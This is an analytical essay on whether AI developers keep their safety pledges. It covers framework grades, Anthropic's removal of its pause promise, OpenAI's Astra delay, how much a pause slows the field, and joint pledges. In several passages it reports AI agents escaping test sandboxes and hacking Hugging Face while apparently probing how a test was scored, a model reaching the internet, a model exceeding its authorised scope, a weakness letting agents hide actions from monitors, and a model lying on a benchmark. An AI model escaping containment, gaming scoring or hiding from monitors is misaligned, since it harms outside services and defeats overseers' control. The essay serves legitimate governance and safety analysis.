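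Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two out of three points.

These low scores may reflect companies not disclosing their practices rather than poor security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to hide how it guards its models from thieves. But each of the three points was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

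High scores can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undercut it. Scores also depend heavily on the grader, as with those for bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults. In July 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. But Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bug bounties. Either OpenAI had changed its programme by December, or Wang and colleagues read the promise more generously than Stein-Perlman did.

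Stein-Perlman also said Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments mention. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which might be a precursor to self-copying. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, because the wording was vague enough to allow it.

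It is also unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because it had promised to. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

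### Grading the safety frameworks

At least 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Their promise to publish a safety framework by the next international summit, in February 2025, is much easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by late 2025, so at least four signatories had not kept the promise.

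xAI met the deadline only in a loose sense. In February 2025 it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed six months later, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded what the twelve frameworks promise. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

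These grades help explain why it is so hard to judge whether companies keep their promises, though they don't measure that themselves. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", so a company could never pause and still not have broken its promise. Precautions against losing control of a model were especially limited, and most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without a clear explanation.

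In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators, based on company policies, research, news reports and a survey. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. All three were among the four companies that hadn't answered the survey, and not answering may also have lowered their grades.

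Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and so let customers add the safety controls they need. The institute also campaigns for strict action on AI risk, and a panel less worried about that risk might have judged the companies less harshly.

The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause if their models reached specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". This is the reviewers' most important finding, and it depends less on their opinions than their other findings do, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

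### When a promise became expensive

Publishing a test result is a small sacrifice for a developer compared with holding back a model or giving up scarce computers. The table lists occasions when a company had to make a sacrifice to keep a pledge, or could see that it soon might have to.

| When | Promise | What the company did | Did it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | OpenAI would give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI | Reportedly refused the team's requests | Reportedly not |
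| May 2025 | Anthropic would add safeguards unless it could rule out a dangerous capability | Added them for Claude Opus 4 | Yes |
| August 2025 | xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a set test | Released one that scored 72% | No, though xAI disagrees |
| February 2026 | Google would run new risk tests after a material gain in performance | Pointed to tests of an earlier model | Disputed |
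| February 2026 | OpenAI would add certain safeguards at High capability | Said some of them didn't apply | Disputed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready | Removed the promise | Rewrote it first |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards | Paused some work, then released Astra | Unclear |

### Claude Opus 4

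Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until 2026 it was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless tests showed that the model was well below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. These mainly added software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

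Anthropic kept its promise, which took money and effort. But the promise was to add protection, and Anthropic could sell the model once it had done so. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost to its operations as reasonable.

Anthropic had also relaxed part of the standard eight days before the release. Until then, its ASL-3 security rules had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revised rules extended the exception to all "sophisticated" insiders, such as an employee who could request temporary access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic said the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it was wrong or because it would have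 been difficult to meet.

Anthropic had already disclosed smaller lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Outsiders would have struggled to discover these lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in a public log, along with its view that they posed minimal risk.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computers

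In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment team and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Because this amount was fixed, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI secured more. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, for example, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total.

Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount. People familiar with its work said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. This matches Jan Leike's complaint when he resigned that month. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

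OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether it kept this pledge. It could also have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver, though that became harder to believe once the team no longer existed. To keep the pledge, OpenAI only had to let safety researchers use computers that the rest of the company also wanted, whereas a promise to pause would have required it to withhold products.

### Three releases and their rules

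In August 2025 xAI adopted an unusually clear rule that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed to write code. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

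It is less clear whether Google broke its pledge. The company had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and so was covered by the earlier evaluations. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If Google did run adequate tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise but explained itself badly.

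That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this classification triggered a requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

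Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Whoever is right, OpenAI's interpretation makes the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably detect. OpenAI also decided what the rule meant after it had a model ready to sell.

These cases come from an organisation that looks for violations, so they can't show how often companies follow their rules. But in all three, the company could judge its own compliance, and nobody outside had the authority to overrule that judgment before release.

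### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2025 version specified that staff would measure a model's capabilities during training. If the model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and Anthropic hadn't put that security in place, they would stop training until it had. As a last resort, the company would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

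Anthropic's policy had always included an exception, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the footnote containing it changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

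On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire scaling policy and removed the general promise to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two narrower promises to delay development and release. Both cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
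- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and needs nine months to make its model safe. The first promise would give it less than five of those months, because Anthropic can resume once its remaining lead is no longer significant. If a careless competitor is close behind from the start, neither promise applies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is most tempted to cut precautions when a competitor is close behind.

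The new conditions also reverse the effect of uncertainty. Under the old policy, Anthropic erred on the side of caution when it was unsure how capable a model was, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

Another change bears more directly on unfriendly AI. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to identify the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic now recommends that the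 whole industry provide such an explanation, but no longer promises to provide one itself.

Anthropic continues some of its safety work in another form. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it thought the model was below the threshold. It now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the danger from other developers' models, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

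### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main stated reason was that if it stopped training, a less careful developer would win. It added that a careful developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported.

Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few people.

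Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

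Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the more awkward reason that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, Gallagher reports. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any pledge is open to this kind of pressure if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

Williams and Freund accept much of this, including the problem of less careful rivals. But they point out that a real pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to solve the problem Anthropic says one company can't. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying going ahead won't have the same effect. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

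They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's may treat the rewrite as permission to weaken theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises, but that doesn't show that those companies were following Anthropic.

Anthropic's main reason, like the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's escape clause, is less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control. Anthropic gave up a promise because of what it expected others to do, and by its own account the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

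Anthropic has kept changing the policy and had released four more versions by 8 July 2026. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. In another, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

### OpenAI's Critical model

Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its Preparedness Framework requires a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training, along with internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI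 said it would give only a small group of testers the full capability.

OpenAI deserves some credit. Weeks before it was sure, it said publicly that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, despite a strong commercial incentive to decide that the model fell just short. It also restricted the capability that had triggered the rule.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether it had specified its Critical safeguards by 7 August. If it had, it had no duty to halt, and pausing only the work that fell short of those safeguards was consistent with the text. If it was still deciding on them, any development of Astra that continued in the meantime broke the promise. OpenAI itself decided when the standard for those safeguards was complete.

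OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of its most dangerous class of model, but it was selling Astra two days after identifying it as such a model. The text allowed this if the safeguards were specified by then, though many readers would assume otherwise. In practice, the promise affected how OpenAI released Astra but did not stop the company from finishing it. That may be enough when the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, since refusals can block many of their requests. Refusals do much less to control a model that pursues goals of its own.

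### Is a rewritten pledge a kept one?

Anthropic can argue that it broke no pledge. It had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it did so openly, before it had a model that would have required it to either pause or break its word. Karnofsky makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and adds that Anthropic had specifically warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

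Williams and Freund compare the rewrite with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise on paper and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its own model added little to the danger. Instead, it dropped the promise and explained why. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. By dropping the promise openly, Anthropic also warns governments and employees not to rely on it to stop itself.

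The opposing view is that people make binding promises because they expect to want to break them. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to his ship's mast with ropes he couldn't undo, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing.

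Some people say they believed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post reported hearing this from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Rewriting the policy probably had no legal consequences. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law, and that this document did not include the promise to pause.

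Anthropic did not violate its own rules. But removing a promise to pause has the same result for everyone else as breaking it, because the promise matters to them only for what the company will do once it has a dangerous model. So a pledge that a company can loosen at any time is better understood as a description of its current plans.

Companies need to correct bad rules, and a notice period would let them do so while still making meaningful promises. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its rules only by the day it takes effect, and it announced the February rewrite the day it took effect. If it had promised that any weaker rule would take effect a year after publication, it could still have weakened the rule, but the old promise would have bound it until February 2027.

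## How much does the field slow when one developer stops?

A developer that keeps a pledge to stop delays its own work, but its rivals can carry on. How much the field slows depends mainly on how long the developer stops and how far ahead it was. In 2026 the pauses lasted days or weeks, and the leads weren't much longer.

### The shorter of the pause and the lead

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of the next and stops for P months, while the follower continues at its usual speed. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built, stops advancing until the leader restarts or the follower catches up, so it is delayed by P or L months, whichever is shorter. Stopping for longer than L months adds no further delay, because by then the follower is advancing the frontier.

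If the leader is three months ahead, a one-month pause therefore delays the frontier by one month and leaves the leader two months ahead. Pausing for a year or stopping permanently delays the frontier by three months. If a developer that isn't in the lead stops, the frontier isn't delayed, though the leader may then feel able to take more precautions.

The real delay could be smaller. A company that pauses one kind of training can use its staff and computers for other work, then restart with a backlog of ideas. Rivals may also speed up if customers and investors move to them.

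### How long are the leads?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had led by June 2026. Epoch AI found that they held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days in 2025, then OpenAI's GPT-5 led for 61 days before GPT-5 Pro replaced it. OpenAI therefore led for at least four months. Leads were shorter in 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March, Anthropic took 12 weeks to release a model that scored higher. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and less than seven weeks later Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points lower, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in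 either score. Seven weeks is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of one frontier developer's lead over another, at least for released models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026. The estimate rises to six months if catching up requires scoring strictly higher than the closed model. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

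*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a narrower set of skills. On short cybersecurity tasks, the best open model matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks, it matched those released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned against applying these figures to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate (October 2026) of six to seven months on cyber tasks.

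American models have led Chinese ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the lead ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The table applies the formula to three of these leads.

| Who keeps going | Lead over them | Delay from a two-week pause | From a six-week pause | From a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier developer | 7 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |
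| Only developers of open models | 4 months | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Only Chinese developers | 7 months | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 months |

The top row shows the delay if one company acts alone. The seven-month delay in the bottom row would require every American developer to stop, and it is still shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Pausing also uses up a leader's lead. A developer seven weeks ahead could pause for two weeks three times before a rival caught up, or more often if it extended its lead between pauses.

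### When followers copy the leader

Followers work faster when they have a leader to copy, which the formula leaves out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers change employers, gossip and reconstruct other companies' methods from public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length, several developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

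Copying can make a pause less effective. If followers can copy the leader's methods twice as fast as the leader invented them, they close a three-month gap in six weeks, so the pause delays the frontier by six weeks instead of three months.

But followers who rely on copying may slow down once they have nobody left to copy. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and pauses for a year. The followers catch up in three months, then progress at half the leader's usual speed, so they make four and a half months' progress in the remaining nine. At the end of the year, the frontier is seven and a half months behind where it would have been without the pause, a delay more than twice the original lead.

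The important figure is therefore how long followers will take to reach the leader's present level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, most published figures instead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. That is easier to estimate because it requires no forecast. Open models were about eight points behind on Epoch's index in early 2026. At the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year, they would need about seven months to close that gap, and at half that rate, about 14 months.

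Followers with little computing power are the most likely to slow down. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Epoch's newsletter, training on a stronger model's outputs probably closes only part of such a gap. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each recently built a leading model and could probably continue without the others.

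The effect on the field also depends on the kind of pause. If a company stops training but keeps selling its current models, rivals can still train on those models' outputs. They can't train on the outputs of a finished model that the company withholds. Withholding a model may therefore slow copiers more than a training pause does, while slowing the developer itself less.

### The Hugging Face breach

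Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined in. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. They did serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, which is the kind of danger Sotala and Yampolskiy described.

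OpenAI had an earlier, milder warning when a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. The company suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026).

OpenAI went further in response to the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

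OpenAI's other reason for slowing down was that Astra, which had not taken part in the breach, might be rated Critical. When OpenAI delayed Astra on 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

### How long did the companies stop?

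The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026. It omits the earlier suspension of the long-running model, and OpenAI did not say how long that suspension lasted.

| Company and dates | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The breach and Astra's cyber ability | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At most about 39 days |
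| OpenAI, 7 August–3 September | Astra's cyber ability | Some work on Astra, and its release | 27 days from warning to release |
| Anthropic, August | Probably its own models' breaches | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October–November | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | Public release of that model | Successor released 17–47 days after the planned date |

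OpenAI hasn't published when the hold on its largest run began. The 39-day limit assumes that it began no earlier than 20 July, the day OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Outsiders also don't know how long Astra was delayed, because the company had not announced a release date.

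Anthropic's pause was narrower. It halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security, according to Business Today. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

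OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The company still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 17 November OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the new model Critical in cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. Within weeks of holding back one model for safety reasons, OpenAI was selling another that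 it rated as riskier than the original GPT-6 Astra.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out, according to 9to5Mac. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, called that summer a breakout period for open models. They judged that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

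During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google. Both companies had probably done most of the training for these models before the pause began, so the releases show that rivals didn't wait, but not that they sped up to take advantage.

Scores from the autumn can be used for a rough test of the formula. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports them from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. At its release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, compared with 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The original GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, so two rivals had passed OpenAI's best public model before the new one came out. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored below 65, shelving it did not delay the public frontier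 once Claude Fable 5.2 was available.

Unreleased models might give a different picture, because a shelved model can still speed up work inside the company.

### Does the slowdown show up in Epoch's index?

There is no visible slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, though that estimate predates OpenAI's September pause.

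GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out 133 days later, and Epoch gave it a score of 167. The trend predicted a gain of about 5.1 points over that period, and the actual gain was about 5.7. Epoch revises its scores slightly over time, so the small difference means little.

The index couldn't detect pauses this short. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, while Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, or roughly ten months of progress. Scores also lag progress, because a model gets one only after its release. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and much of that work was presumably finished before July. If the summer pause slowed OpenAI's progress, the effect would appear mainly in later models.

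No one can observe what would have happened without the pause. Astra might have come out in early August and put the index above its trend.

### What the companies did with the time

The best argument for a short pause is that it gives a developer time to fix a known fault. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

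OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. Without production safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the figures are OpenAI's own, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it.

The repairs were incomplete, and the research model reached the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. During the pause that followed, the company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

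METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

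A few weeks can be long enough to strengthen a test environment, even if developers find more flaws in it later. But a few weeks is probably too short to work out how to make a much more capable model safe, which is the most important problem in preventing unfriendly AI.

The new safeguards could eventually delay OpenAI more than the pauses did, because a permanent requirement keeps slowing a developer after a pause would have ended. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, the computing used to run models, adds about 20% to the computing required. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI could then run only about 83% as much monitored inference. If progress depended entirely on that work, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of two months a year. The real loss is probably much smaller, because OpenAI can buy more computers and inference is only part of AI development.

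### Did the pauses influence anyone else?

A pause might also slow rivals by setting an example. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source saying the breach had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. Anthropic suspended some of its own training that August, but its models had also escaped from tests, so it had a reason to act whatever OpenAI did. Rivals may have been responding to the breach rather than to OpenAI's pause.

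A shared cause might lead developers to stop together. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Meta had reported similar escapes. If the fault lies in methods that all the developers use, OpenAI's repairs protect only OpenAI until the others make the same repairs.

The evidence that pausing puts pressure on governments is also mixed. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra, and in late September it signed the White House accord. But Trump rejected a slowdown, and the accord was voluntary. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about escaped agents, so the breaches probably did more than the pauses to get officials to act. A pause that lasted 11 days, and that the public didn't learn had ended until three weeks later, is also a weaker signal of danger than the one Williams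 and Freund had in mind.

### Incidents, security needs and pledges

A developer evidently doesn't need a pledge of restraint to stop for a few weeks. Most of the pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result. No published promise is known to have required OpenAI to stop training after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its Preparedness Framework. The September pause also followed an escape, and Anthropic suspended training environments six months after it dropped its general promise to pause.

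A pledge played its clearest role in the delay to Astra. Once OpenAI decided the model might be Critical under its framework, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model. OpenAI might have taken these steps anyway after the breach, but the framework gave it a reason to take them whether or not Astra had already attacked anyone.

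That is an important advantage over waiting for an incident. Hugging Face survived the July breach and could tell OpenAI about it. If the first serious escape involves an AI that people can't detect or contain, a pause afterwards will come too late.

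## What would make a joint pledge to slow down hold?

A conditional pledge is a promise to stop or slow down if named rivals do the same. It addresses developers' fear of stopping alone, because none of them has to act until the others do. But each developer then has to know what the others are doing. For the pledge to hold, the developers need a shared measure of progress, an agreed limit, proof that everyone is keeping to it, and a penalty for anyone who isn't. People inside and outside AI companies proposed several forms of joint restraint in 2026, but none of the proposals had all four.

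### Fear and temptation

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, as in Han and colleagues' model, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the comparison is exact, a conditional pledge won't work by itself.

Suppose a developer values both companies slowing down at 3, both racing at 1, and slowing down while its rival races at 0. Whether it would match a rival's slowdown depends on how much it values racing while its rival slows down. If it values that at only 2, perhaps because it is frightened of what it might build, it would rather slow down as long as its rival does too. If the rival keeps its word with probability q, slowing down is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so slowing down is better once q exceeds one half. Only doubt about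 its rival would stop this developer from slowing down, and good evidence can remove that doubt.

If racing alone is worth 4, the developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would sign a joint pledge and then cheat. The pledge can hold only if others would catch the cheating quickly and respond, or if someone would punish it.

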